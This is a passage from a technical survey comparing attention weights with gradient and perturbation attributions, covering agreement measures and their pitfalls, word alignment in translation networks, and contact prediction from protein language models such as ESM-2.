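Jukić and colleagues recommend Pearson's r instead of Kendall's τ. They compared four gradient-related methods on four text datasets and two networks, and r was consistently higher than τ. The two coefficients have different scales, however, so a higher r doesn't show that it is the better measure. For scores that follow a joint normal distribution, τ = (2/π) arcsin r. On the SST film reviews, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had an r of 0.54 and a τ of 0.35 in an LSTM, close to the 0.36 given by the formula. On the longer IMDB reviews, r was 0.60 and τ was 0.28 instead of the expected 0.41, which fits the noisy-tail explanation better. Attribution scores are rarely normal, so this is only a rough check. Neely and colleagues got similar results with Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations.

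Noise in the tail of the rankings, among the low-ranked words, may not fully explain the weak correlations between attention and gradients. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) acknowledge that irrelevant words may lower τ. But they point out that this noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and the effects of deleting words, and that correlation was about 0.25 higher on average than the one between attention and gradients. Their argument is reasonable, though it assumes that the tail is equally noisy for all three scores.

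One remedy is to compare only the top N words and use the scores to choose N. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, keep each word whose score is above the sentence's average and higher than the scores of both neighbouring words. They tested this on a Transformer that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The average number of words selected ranged from about 4.5 for a method based on Shapley values to 7.3 for integrated gradients, compared with four highlighted by human annotators.

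Choosing N this way mainly raised the agreement of integrated gradients and gradient times input with the other methods. For gradient times input, agreement improved by 0.10 over a fixed N of 1 and by 0.02 over an N of 4, but did not improve over values of N above 5. Part of the gain may come from longer lists, which overlap more by chance. The agreement score for two methods is 0.5, rather than 0, when their lists have no words in common. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) notes that a low N can leave out important words, while a high N adds unimportant ones and artificially raises agreement.

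Neighbouring words have no obvious equivalent in a list of pairs. A rule that carries over more easily takes the smallest set of pairs that makes up a given share of the total score. With a share of 70%, the attention list in the six-pair example is A, B and C, and the gradient list is A and C. Random lists of lengths N₁ and N₂, drawn from M pairs, would have N₁N₂/M pairs in common on average. Here that is 3 × 2/6 = 1, and the two lists have two pairs in common. One should fix the share before looking at the agreement, because trying many values will eventually produce a flattering result.

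### Items that score high with everything

Two methods can also agree because both give high scores to the same items, whatever those items are paired with. In this example, three outputs each have a score for inputs X, Y and Z:

| Output | Attention (X, Y, Z) | Gradient (X, Y, Z) | Attention after correction | Gradient after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65, 0.27, 0.08 | 5.5, 3.3, 1.2 | 0.05, −0.03, −0.02 | −0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
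| 2 | 0.56, 0.31, 0.13 | 6.4, 2.9, 0.7 | −0.04, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.4, −0.1, −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.59, 0.32, 0.09 | 6.1, 2.8, 1.1 | −0.01, 0.02, −0.01 | 0.1, −0.2, 0.1 |

The original scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.96, and the top three pairs are the same. The scores agree only because X scores higher than Y, and Y higher than Z, for every output. Relative to its usual level, attention connects X most strongly with output 1, while the gradient connects it least strongly with output 1. Subtracting each input's average score changes the correlation to −1.

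The usual remedy is the average-product correction, which Dunn, Wahl and Gloor (2008), in *Mutual information without the influence of phylogeny or entropy dramatically improves residue contact prediction*, introduced for finding related positions in families of proteins. It subtracts the score that one would expect from the two items' general levels:

S′ᵢⱼ = Sᵢⱼ − (average of row i × average of column j) / overall average

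If every score is a row factor multiplied by a column factor, the correction reduces them all to zero. In a complete attention matrix, each row sums to 1, so all row averages are equal and the correction subtracts the column average, as in the table. This also lowers the scores of attention sinks, whose columns are high throughout.

Some positions can have higher scores overall than others because of noise alone. *Synthetic protein alignments by CCMgen quantify noise in residue-residue contact prediction* (Vorberg, Seemayer and Söding, 2018) studies this in a statistical model that estimates how strongly each amino acid at one position goes with each amino acid at another. The score for a pair of positions is the norm of these estimates. A norm adds up squares, so random errors increase it instead of cancelling. Positions where many different amino acids occur have more non-zero estimates,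 and therefore higher scores, even when they are unrelated to any other position. The uncorrected scores form stripes along the rows and columns of these positions, which the average-product correction removes. A correction based only on each position's variability removes almost as much of the striping. Saliency scores that use a norm could have the same bias.

The correction can also remove real information. If one gene really regulates hundreds of others, its high average is correct, and subtracting it moves the gene's true pairs down the ranking. The formula also needs mostly positive scores. With signed derivatives, the overall average can be close to zero, and dividing by it gives meaningless results. Agreement is therefore best reported both before and after the correction. The correction removes the token totals that Maiorca and colleagues compared.

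### Distance and position effects

Neighbouring words and amino acids often have high scores under any method. A sequence of 100 positions has 4,950 pairs, of which 99 are neighbours. If both methods rank all the neighbours first, they share all of their top 99 pairs, whereas the formula N²/M gives about 2 shared pairs by chance. This overlap would be overwhelming evidence of agreement under the hypergeometric test, although ranking pairs by distance alone would have produced the same list.

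A better baseline keeps the distances and destroys everything else:

1. Group the pairs by the distance between their positions.
2. Shuffle one method's scores within each group.
3. Compute the agreement again, and repeat the shuffling many times.

In the example, every shuffled list still has the 99 neighbours at the top, so the observed overlap is no higher than the baseline. If scores depend on absolute position, as they do when the first token is an attention sink, one can instead shuffle scores between examples, keeping each score at its position.

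Another option is to leave out close pairs. Vorberg and colleagues ignore pairs of amino acids fewer than six positions apart, and *Disentangling Direct from Indirect Co-Evolution of Residues in Protein Alignments* gives separate results for pairs at least 3, 12 and 24 positions apart. This is simpler than shuffling, but it leaves in any distance effect among the remaining pairs.

Larger sets of top-ranked words overlap more by chance, so their overlap needs to be compared with that of random sets of the same sizes. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026) applied integrated gradients to language models to find which words mattered for predicting the next word and which mattered for predicting a reader's brain activity. For each task, they took the smallest set of words that made up a given share of the total score.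 The Jaccard index between the two sets was 0.1 to 0.2 for shares up to 10%, and above 0.8 for a share of 98%. Up to a share of 80%, the overlap was 1.5 to 2 times that of such random sets.

The random sets could come from anywhere in the text, but the important words for both tasks were often near the end. Some of the excess overlap may therefore occur because recent words tend to rank highly in both tasks. Comparing the overlap with that of random sets matched for position as well as size would show how much.

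### How the choice of measure changes the result

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists what they count as disagreement between two explanations of the same prediction. Twenty-one mentioned different top features, 19 mentioned different signs, and 18 mentioned a different order among the top features. All but one said that importance values from different methods are not directly comparable, which is a reason not to rely on Pearson correlation.

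Krishna and colleagues turned the answers into six measures. One is top-N overlap. A stricter one, rank agreement, counts a shared item only if it has the same rank in both lists. At N = 3 in the six-pair example, the overlap is complete but rank agreement is 1/3, because B and C have swapped places.

They applied the measures to six explanation methods. One of the networks predicted a risk score for criminal defendants from seven features, and the methods agreed more on which features belonged in the top five than they did on the stricter measures. Part of the reason is that there were only seven features, so even two random lists of five share 3.6 on average and at least three. Rank agreement fell as N increased, whereas overlap has to reach 100% once N covers all seven features. A larger N can therefore make the same methods look more similar by overlap and less similar by rank agreement.

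For a network that classifies news articles, Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words, a quarter of the average text. Saliency and gradient times input had an overlap of 0.61, compared with about 0.25 by chance. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, which they describe as disagreement on over 90% of the top features. But random rankings of 44 words would have a rank agreement of only about 0.02, so a value near 0.1 would still be several times higher than chance.

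Two runs of the same method can look stable on one measure and unstable on another. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated a sampling-based approximation of Shapley values on the same network and inputs. They measured the distance between the two lists of scores and the Jaccard index of the top three features, and compared both with baselines from simulated random variation. For a Transformer that predicts loan defaults, almost no comparisons exceeded the baseline for distance, but 49% exceeded the baseline for the top three. When several features have similar scores, small changes are enough to reorder them. The exact percentages depend on the simulation, and Hwang and colleagues describe the baselines as pragmatic yardsticks.

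Small differences in how overlap is defined can also change the score. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi et al., 2026) compares eight methods for predicting which genes change activity when one gene is turned down. It uses two scores, which measure recovery rather than agreement, but the arithmetic is the same. The scores are identical when both lists have at least N genes. When a list is shorter, "Overlap" divides the number of shared genes by the length of the observed list, while "Precision" divides it by the length of the predicted list. If the experiment finds 200 affected genes, a method predicts 4,000, and N is 4,000, Overlap can reach 100% but Precision can't exceed 5%.

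As N rose from 50 to as many as 4,000, the method ranked best by Precision changed in 86.7% of the tests, compared with at most 33.3% for Overlap, Pearson correlation and squared error. The predicted lists were too long because of a flaw in the significance test. Many methods predict a single activity profile per experiment, and the evaluation copied it many times and treated each copy as a separate cell. With 100 copies and 100 control cells, this multiplied the test statistic by about 7.6 without adding information.

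Some recent papers report several measures or cutoffs. *MCIR* (2026) gives Kendall's tau for the full ranking and the Jaccard index for the top of the ranking, and *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) shows overlap for the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features. This lets readers see whether a conclusion depends on one choice of measure or cutoff, though it doesn't settle which measure is right.

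### Why no fixed number counts as moderate agreement

In the six-pair example, the same two rankings score 0.97 with Pearson, 0.77 with Spearman, 0.60 with Kendall, 0.50 with top-2 overlap and 0.33 with the top-2 Jaccard index. If anything above 0.5 counts as moderate agreement, they pass on the first three measures and fail on the last two. Statistical significance doesn't provide a cutoff either, since it depends heavily on the number of items. For long news articles, Jain and Wallace found an average τ of only 0.20 between attention and gradients, yet the correlation was significant in 99% of cases. They call how strong such correlations should be "admittedly subjective".

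The highest agreement one can expect is often well below 1. In Hwang and colleagues' loan data, two runs of the same method on the same network put a different feature first in 43% of comparisons, and in those cases no other method could match both runs. Sarpong and Commey argue that, even without random variation, disagreement is informative only when two methods are meant to measure the same quantity, with the same output and the same baseline. Attention weights and input gradients are different quantities, and how closely they should agree depends on the network.

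A Kendall's τ of 0.4 between attention and gradients could be nearly as high as possible if repeated runs of the gradient method agree with each other at only 0.45. It could also be almost meaningless if shuffling the scores among pairs of inputs the same distance apart still gives 0.35.

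## Word alignments and other links between words

Word alignment is the task of finding which words correspond to each other in a sentence and its translation. Researchers have aligned a few hundred sentence pairs by hand for several pairs of languages, so one can check how many of the hand-made links an attention or gradient ranking recovers. Links within one language, such as between a verb and its subject, allow similar tests.

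### Alignment error rate

Li (2022), in *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning*, describes an alignment as a set of links, each of which joins a source position to a target position. A word can have several links. The German word "übermorgen", for instance, corresponds to all four words of "the day after tomorrow". Some links are debatable, so annotators often mark each one as either sure or merely possible. If A is the set of links that a method proposes, S the set of sure links, and P the set of sure and possible links together, the alignment error rate is

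AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

where the bars stand for the number of links in a set. Lower is better. Possible links never count as errors, whether the method proposes them or leaves them out.

Suppose annotators align "the European Economic Area" with "la zone économique européenne". They mark four sure links (la–the, zone–Area, économique–Economic and européenne–European) and one possible link, la–Area, because the form of the article depends on the noun. A method then proposes these links:

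| French word | Proposed English word | Sure link | Sure or possible link |
|---|---|---|---|
| la | Area | No | Yes |
| zone | Area | Yes | Yes |
| économique | Economic | Yes | Yes |
| européenne | Area | No | No |

The error rate is 1 − (2 + 3)/(4 + 4) = 37.5%.

The simplest way to get links from pair scores is to take the highest-scoring source word for each target word. The error rate then depends only on which source word scores highest for each target word. This rule gives each target word exactly one link, so a network that translates into German can find only one of the four links for "übermorgen". The error rate for that word alone would be 1 − (1 + 1)/(1 + 4) = 60%, even though the proposed link is correct. Researchers therefore often train one network for each direction and combine the links.

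### Smoothed gradients and attention

In 2019, Ding and colleagues compared gradients with attention in a convolutional network, an LSTM and a Transformer. They trained these on between 0.4 and 1.9 million sentence pairs of English with German, French or Romanian. They then fed each network a human translation word by word and used gradient times input to score each source word's influence on the probability of each target word. A smoothed version averages the scores from 30 noisy copies of the source embeddings. The table shows error rates in percent for German and English, with both directions combined.

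| Network | Attention | Gradient times input | Smoothed gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 37.5 | 26.8 | 22.3 |
| LSTM | 36.9 | 38.6 | 23.7 |
| Transformer | 42.3 | 77.4 | 29.0 |

Ding and colleagues report an improvement over attention of 10 to 20 points. In individual translation directions, it ranged from 2.6 points (the convolutional network, English to French) to 22.8 points (the Transformer, French to English). Smoothing attention with the same noise usually made it worse. Too little noise left the Transformer's scores erratic, and too much made its alignments almost random.

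Human translations may contain words to which a network assigns low probability, so Ding and colleagues also tested the methods on the networks' own translations. They had no human alignments for these and used an automatic aligner as the reference. The smoothed gradients again did better than attention in every network and translation direction.

Keeping the sign of the gradient helped in some networks. In one German sentence, the average absolute derivative linked "nur" ("only") to the English word "should", although the reference translation leaves "nur" out. Gradient times input gave "nur" a large negative score, so it could not be the top-scoring word. For French and English, the smoothed absolute score had an error rate of 21.6% in the convolutional network, compared with 8.5% for smoothed gradient times input. In the Transformer, the rates were almost equal, at 15.6% and 15.3%.

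Ding and colleagues compared gradients with a weak attention score for the Transformer, the average over heads in the last layer, so their comparison overstates the advantage of gradients. From German to English, this score had an error rate of 53.4%, against 36.4% for smoothed gradients. On the same language pair, attention in Kobayashi and colleagues' best layer had an error rate of 29.8%, or 25.0% with value weighting, when they assigned each row to the word the network had just read. When they assigned each row to the next word, both error rates were higher than that of smoothed gradients.

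So attention can recover alignments better than gradients, but only for a word that the network has already been given. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, point out that we learn less from this about how source words influence the next prediction. That is a drawback for someone who wants to know why the network chose a word, but not for someone who only wants the alignment.

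Attention is still used for alignment. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) describes a system that translates speech while the speaker is still talking, and uses attention to decide when it has received enough speech to continue. It selects eight heads per language pair in a Gemma language model by comparing each head's top-ranked source word with alignments from GPT-5-mini. In a diagnostic sample, source words received only about 17% of the attention weight, and most of the rest went to other parts of the prompt. The system uses only the weights on source words, so it can still rank those words by weight.

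### Attention to tokens that translate nothing

Translation networks often put most of their attention on the end-of-sentence marker or the final full stop of the source sentence. Ferrando and Costa-jussà studied this in a German–English Transformer. When each row of attention weights was assigned to the next word, incorrect alignments to these tokens made up 60.6% of all alignment errors in the best layer. They argue that the network uses these tokens to control how much it draws on the source sentence rather than the translation so far (the prefix).

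They tested this in several steps:

1. They added a little noise to the source embeddings, left the prefix unchanged, and measured the variance of the correct next word's probability over the noisy copies. This variance is their measure of the source's contribution.
2. They did the same with noise in the prefix and an unchanged source.
3. They calculated smoothed gradients with respect to the prefix words, to see which earlier words affected the prediction.
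4. They compared the results with the attention weights and the lengths of the value vectors.

Their main example contains the phrase "ladies and gentlemen". "Gentlemen" depended heavily on the prefix and had a large gradient for "ladies", but most of its attention was on the final tokens. The end marker's value vector was close to zero in every head. A head that attends only to this marker therefore adds almost nothing from the source, while the skip connection still carries information from the prefix. In five networks trained from different random starting points, the full stop sometimes had the near-zero value vector instead.

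The pattern also appears across the whole test set. More than half of the attention fell on the final tokens for 49.1% of prepositions and similar words, compared with 6.8% of numbers and 4.5% of auxiliary verbs. This makes sense because a preposition can often be predicted from the words before it ("thanking" makes "for" likely), whereas a number usually has to come from the source.

Attention can fail to recover an alignment and still be faithful to how the network makes its prediction. If the network predicts "gentlemen" mainly from "ladies and", a link to the German word would be correct as a translation but would misdescribe the prediction. Seeing this requires the value vectors, because from the weights alone one could equally conclude that the full stop was important.

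The evidence for faithfulness is weaker than the evidence for the alignment errors. The comparison between attention and the two contributions rests largely on one sentence, and Ferrando and Costa-jussà give no correlation for it. Their noise test is also closely related to gradients. For small noise with standard deviation σⱼ at word j, the variance of the probability P is approximately

Σⱼ σⱼ² ‖∂P/∂xⱼ‖²

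where xⱼ is the word's embedding. They set σⱼ to 1% of the embedding's length, so the test mostly shows that attention to the final tokens goes together with small source gradients. That is agreement between two methods, and it inherits the gradient's problems with saturation. If the network is almost certain of a word, the variance can be small for both the source and the prefix.

Attention weights still contain some alignment information. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà set the weights on the final tokens to zero, the error rate fell from 47.7% to 39.3% for the next word and from 29.8% to 23.5% for the word just read. They then weighted each head by the size of the gradients with respect to its value vectors, which reduced the error rate for the word just read to 22.1%, close to the 21.0% of GIZA++, a statistical program designed for word alignment.

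Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, tested faithfulness more systematically, but with deletions instead of gradients. They masked parts of a recording, measured how much the prediction of each word changed, and compared these changes with encoder-decoder attention. They conclude that attention captures about 50% of the relevance of the input. When they masked the encoder's output instead of the recording, the figure rose to between 52% and 75% at best. This suggests that some of the mismatch comes from the encoder, which mixes information from different moments before the attention step. The percentages are probably best read as correlations, since they measured similarity by Pearson correlation, and a correlation of 0.5 would mean that attention accounts for only a quarter of the variance.

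### Verbs, pronouns and the words that determine them

Ding and colleagues themselves advise against using word alignment to judge saliency methods, because the correct alignment is often ambiguous. They suggest grammatical agreement as a clearer test. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", only "pictures" determines that the verb is "do" and not "does".

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) tests BERT on about 2,100 such sentences. Each test hides the verb, pronoun or determiner and checks whether each method gives a high score to the cue, the word that determines the hidden one. BERT predicted the hidden word correctly in 96% of cases, so it must have used the cue in most of them. Yet raw attention did worse than random scores at finding the cue. Attention sinks can explain why the cue had a small share of the weight. But raw attention also did worse than random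 scores on a measure that depends only on the ranking, and one or two sinks at the top should lower the cue's rank only slightly. Weighting attention by value vectors improved the results considerably.

Gradient scores found the cues only in the early layers. The test's design may explain this. It differentiates with respect to the vectors at each layer, and by the later layers, information about "pictures" may already have moved to other positions, including that of the hidden verb. A gradient with respect to the original embeddings doesn't have this problem.

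Pronouns are harder because the word that determines them can be in an earlier sentence. In *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) compared gradients with attention in the same English–French networks. They used 650 translations in which people had marked the context words that determine a pronoun or word choice. Their gradient score measures how strongly each context word affects the difference between the predictions with and without context. For attention, they tried the average over all heads and the single head that best matched the annotations.

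Gradients were the most robust choice overall, though results varied a lot between sentences. The best attention head had an unfair advantage, since finding it requires the annotations. It also lost the most accuracy when an automatic method, instead of the annotators, chose which French words to explain. Sarti and colleagues suggest that a head that works for one kind of link may not work for others.

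One of their examples shows why matching human annotations can be the wrong goal. A text says that a mob of market women forced the King and Madam Elizabeth back to Paris, and then continues with "they". The network translated "they" as "elles", the feminine form, although French uses "ils" for a mixed group. The gradient score pointed to the mob of market women, which is not what "they" refers to but plausibly explains the network's mistake.

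Abnar and Zuidema describe a similar case for attention. In a sentence where their network predicted the wrong verb form, both rollout and attention flow gave a high score to a plural noun that was not the verb's subject. Making that noun singular reversed the prediction. This is a single example, but changing the input makes it more convincing than the scores alone.

### Gradients with respect to attention weights

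Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, tested whether gradients or average attention better predict which heads can improve a translation. Their gradients are taken with respect to an attention weight instead of an input. For a head with output cₜ = Σₛ αₜₛvₛ and a loss L, which measures the model's error, this derivative is

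∂L/∂αₜₛ = (∂L/∂cₜ) · vₛ

The weight αₜₛ doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so a head that gives a word zero weight can still have a large gradient with respect to that weight, which means that more attention to the word would change the output. By contrast, an input's derivative through a single head is proportional to αₜₛ, so it is zero when the weight is zero. The gradient with respect to a weight is also specific to one head, whereas an input gradient combines the effects of all heads and layers.

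Maka and colleagues used this to rank combinations of an attention head and a relation, rather than pairs of words. The English pronoun "it" can become "er", "sie" or "es" in German, depending on the noun it refers to, and their ten relations include those from the German pronoun to the German noun and to the English pronoun. Some relations differ only in whether the model is reading a word or about to predict it.

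The models were EuroLLM 1.7B and 9B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Gemma 3 1B. Each test item had a correct translation and one or more versions with a wrong word, and a model was right if it gave the correct version the highest probability. Maka and colleagues calculated the gradients of a loss that counts only the items a model gets wrong, and averaged them over the dataset. Then, for every combination of head and relation, they set the head's attention on that relation to 0.99 and measured the change in accuracy. This took 3,840 runs for EuroLLM 1.7B. The table shows the Pearson correlations with the change in accuracy.

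| Model and test | Attention, all combinations | Gradient, all combinations | Attention, where accuracy rose | Gradient, where accuracy rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 1.7B, German pronouns | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| EuroLLM 9B, German pronouns (fewer relations) | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 1B, German pronouns | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, German pronouns | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
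| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, French pronouns | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, German verbs omitted in English | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

Gradients have a large advantage over attention among the combinations that raised accuracy, but over all combinations the advantage is smaller and sometimes absent. For EuroLLM 1.7B, the Spearman correlation over all combinations is 0.18 for attention and 0.17 for gradients. Since we don't know in advance which combinations will raise accuracy, the last column overstates how well gradients predict the outcome of an arbitrary change. Gradients still work well for making a shortlist. In Qwen's two tests other than German pronouns, every combination with a statistically significant gain was in the top 1% of the gradient ranking.

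A plausible explanation for the weaker results elsewhere is that the derivative describes a small increase in one weight with the others held constant, while raising a weight to 0.99 takes almost all attention away from every other position. Accuracy can then fall because the head no longer attends to a word it needs, which has little to do with the relation being tested. For single test items, the gradient changed sign as the weight moved between 0.01 and 0.99. Averaging over the dataset removed most of this irregularity.

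The comparison also favours gradients because the loss uses the correct answers, while average attention doesn't. The choice of loss mattered a great deal too. Maka and colleagues measured how well each version ranked the helpful combinations at the top of the list, with 1 as a perfect score. For EuroLLM 1.7B, their loss scored 0.54, while the log-probability of the correct word alone, which ignores the competing wrong words, scored 0.005.

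High attention, however, often had no measurable effect on accuracy. In EuroLLM 1.7B, one head in layer 14 gave a lot of weight to the English pronoun when the model was about to produce the German one. Ranking words by this head's attention would recover the real link between the two pronouns. But changing the weight to values between 0.01 and 0.99 made no statistically significant difference to pronoun accuracy. Maka and colleagues suspect that other heads do the same job, and point to one in layer 15 that attends to the same pronoun. If so, the model may well depend on the link without depending on that particular head.

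## Contacts in protein language models

In tests on proteins, the correct pairs come from physical measurements, so they don't depend on annotators' judgment as they do in word alignment. A protein is a chain of residues, each of which is one of 20 kinds of amino acid. The chain folds into a compact shape, so residues that are far apart along it can touch. Two residues are in contact if they are within a certain distance of each other in the measured structure, usually 8 ångströms (a little under a millionth of a millimetre).

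Residues that touch in the folded protein tend to evolve together. If a large residue fits against a small one, a mutation that enlarges the small one would push the chain apart unless the large one has become smaller. The residues at these two positions therefore vary together in an alignment of the protein's versions from many species. For decades, researchers have used statistical models to predict contacts from such alignments. These models fit all pairs at once, because two residues that both touch a third can also vary together without touching each other.

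A protein language model trains on single sequences instead of alignments. It learns to predict hidden residues from the others in the sequence. The residues in contact with a hidden residue in the folded protein help to predict it, so the network can learn to depend on contacts even though its training data contain no structures. Most of the experiments below use ESM-2, a family of Transformers with 8 million to 15 billion parameters.

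The usual score is the precision of the top L/2 long-range pairs, where L is the number of residues and long-range means at least 24 positions apart. Precision is the share of these top pairs that are real contacts. For a protein of 100 residues, the score covers the top 50 of 2,926 pairs. A random ranking scores low because contacts are rare. In ubiquitin, a protein of 76 residues, 111 of the 2,080 pairs at least 12 positions apart are contacts, so random pairs would have a precision of about 5%. The score can't reach 1 if the protein has fewer than L/2 long-range contacts.

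### The categorical Jacobian

Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, introduced the categorical Jacobian to get contacts from ESM-2 without any labelled structures. It takes six steps:

1. Replace the residue at position i with amino acid a, run the network, and record the 20 logits at every position.
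2. Subtract the logits for the original sequence. Repeating this for every i and a gives a table with entries J[i, a, j, b], the change in the logit of amino acid b at position j.
3. Centre the table by subtracting averages over the amino acids.
4. Reduce the 20 × 20 block for each pair of positions to one number with the Frobenius norm.
5. Apply the average-product correction, which removes each position's general level.
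6. Average the scores for (i, j) and (j, i).

For 100 residues, the table has 2,000 × 2,000 = 4 million entries. Adding the same amount to all 20 logits at a position does not change the predicted probabilities, so centring subtracts the average over b to remove such changes. It also subtracts the average over a, which removes whatever all the substitutions at i have in common, including the logits for the original sequence. The block then describes how the 20 versions of the sequence differ from each other, regardless of which one occurs in nature.

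Thorstenson follows this order, whereas Zhang and colleagues symmetrise the full table before taking norms. The results can differ slightly because entries with opposite signs partly cancel when averaged first.

On 1,431 proteins, the categorical Jacobian of the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 had an average precision of 0.80. A linear model fitted to each protein's alignment scored 0.67, and ESM-2's contact head, a supervised predictor that uses the attention weights, scored 0.87. Zhang and colleagues counted residues up to 10 ångströms apart as touching, so these figures are higher than they would be under a stricter definition.

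### Whole substitutions and true derivatives

Despite its name, the categorical Jacobian contains the effects of whole substitutions, not derivatives. In a linear model the difference doesn't matter, because a step of any size gives the model's own table of couplings between positions.

In ESM-2, the accuracy of the recovered contacts depends heavily on the size of the change to the input. Zhang and colleagues estimated ordinary derivatives by slightly changing the numbers that encode a residue, but these small changes barely affected the output. Larger changes gave more accurate contacts, and full substitutions did best on a set of 383 proteins. Saturation could explain this pattern.

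However, Zhang and colleagues calculated the derivatives from differences between two runs of the network, so this is not quite a test of the gradients that backpropagation gives. When the step is very small, rounding error can obscure the difference, a problem backpropagation avoids because it has no step size. Rounding could therefore explain some of the poor results for small steps, but it probably doesn't explain why full substitutions did better than fairly large steps.

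Marshall, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *The structure-fitness landscape of pairwise relations in generative sequence models*, used true derivatives to find contacts. They compute a score, pairwise saliency, by differentiating every output with respect to every input at an all-zero input, which encodes no residue at any position. The later steps are nearly the same as for the categorical Jacobian. But their models were much smaller, and each was trained on an alignment of a single family of enzymes that break down penicillin. An all-zero input is a natural reference point for the simplest of these models, which are linear up to the final softmax, but it is less clear what a derivative there would mean in ESM-2.

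The advantage of full substitutions may not carry over to other molecules either. *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL* (2026) found that the categorical Jacobian was noisy for RNA language models and that perturbing the embeddings gave a clearer signal.

### Contacts from attention heads

Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, predicted contacts from the attention weights of ESM-1b, a predecessor of ESM-2. ESM-1b has 33 layers with 20 heads each, so they had 660 scores for each pair of residues after symmetrising each head's weights and applying the average-product correction. They combined these scores into a probability of contact using a logistic regression fitted to 20 proteins with known structures. The regression used a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero, which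 left 102 heads with nonzero coefficients.

On 14,842 other proteins, the regression had a long-range precision of 53.3%. Gremlin, a standard program that fits a statistical model to each alignment, had 52.2% with the best alignments available. Rao and colleagues then varied how much the readout could learn from labels:

| Readout of ESM-1b | Precision (%) |
|---|---|
| Single head with the largest coefficient | 38.1 |
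| Unweighted average of the top five heads | 45.2 |
| Unweighted average of the top ten heads | 49.4 |
| Regression fitted to one protein | 50.6 |
| Regression fitted to 20 proteins | 53.3 |
| Regression fitted to Gremlin's predictions for 20 proteins | 51.3 |

One labelled protein was nearly enough, although the result depended heavily on which protein was used. This suggests that ESM-1b's weights already contain most of the information about contacts, and that the labels mainly identify the right heads. For the last row, which uses no measured structures, Rao and colleagues treated Gremlin's top-ranked pairs as real contacts, and precision fell by only two percentage points.

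The attention heads are fairly specialised. One head had a strong positive association with contacts between residues 3 to 5 positions apart, but a strong negative association with long-range contacts.

Some of the apparent errors were real contacts. In one case, the predicted pairs touched between two copies of the protein that bind to each other, not within a single chain. The benchmark counts such pairs as wrong because it uses the structure of only one chain. Most other false positives were within a few positions of a true contact.

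### Ten averaged heads against the Jacobian

In June 2026, Thorstenson compared the two approaches. The attention method ranks all heads by their precision on ten labelled proteins and averages the corrected weights of the top ten heads, without fitting any coefficients. The table shows the results for the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 on two test sets: 200 proteins from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, and 29 proteins that Thorstenson screened for overlap with ESM-2's training data.

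| Method | Labelled proteins used | Precision, older benchmark | Precision, screened proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten selected heads | 10 | 0.762 | 0.459 |
| Best single head | 10 | 0.678 | 0.396 |
| Categorical Jacobian | 0 | 0.733 | 0.369 |

The averaged heads did better than the Jacobian on both sets, and on the screened proteins the difference of 0.09 was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The single head also scored higher than the Jacobian on the screened proteins, but that difference was not significant. On the older benchmark, the Jacobian did clearly better than the single head.

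Other models gave similar results on the screened proteins. In the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, the averaged heads scored 0.463 and the Jacobian scored 0.369. In ESM-1b, the scores were 0.348 and 0.289. For ProtT5-XL, an encoder-decoder model, Thorstenson used a variant of the Jacobian that measures how far each position's last-layer vector moves instead of how the logits change. The averaged heads scored 0.418 and this variant scored 0.359. Thorstenson points out that these are not independent confirmations, because all the models ran on the same 29 proteins.

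The smallest ESM-2, with 8 million parameters, was an exception. On the older benchmark, its ten averaged heads scored 0.211 and the Jacobian scored 0.234. Ten heads seem to be too many for this model, because one head has most of the contact information and averaging it with nine others dilutes it. That head alone scored 0.249, and an average of three heads scored 0.275. The comparison slightly favours the average of three, because Thorstenson chose three after trying several numbers on the test proteins.

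The averaged heads also need far less computation, since the attention weights come from a single forward pass, while the Jacobian needs 19 for every residue. On the same hardware, the median time per protein with the 650-million-parameter model was 30 seconds for the Jacobian and 0.05 seconds for the averaged heads. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the times were 87 seconds and 0.054 seconds. Ranking the heads adds about ten forward passes, but only once per model.

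Which method looks better also depends partly on the measure. For 40 proteins from the older benchmark, Thorstenson calculated the gap between the average score of contacts and the average score of all other pairs, in units of their standard deviation. The gap was 1.27 for the categorical Jacobian, 1.35 for the variant that uses last-layer vectors, and 1.24 for the averaged heads. The Jacobian therefore separates contacts from other pairs at least as well over the whole map, but the averaged heads are more accurate at the top of the ranking, which matters more to someone who plans to check only the highest-ranked pairs.

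### Overlap with the training data

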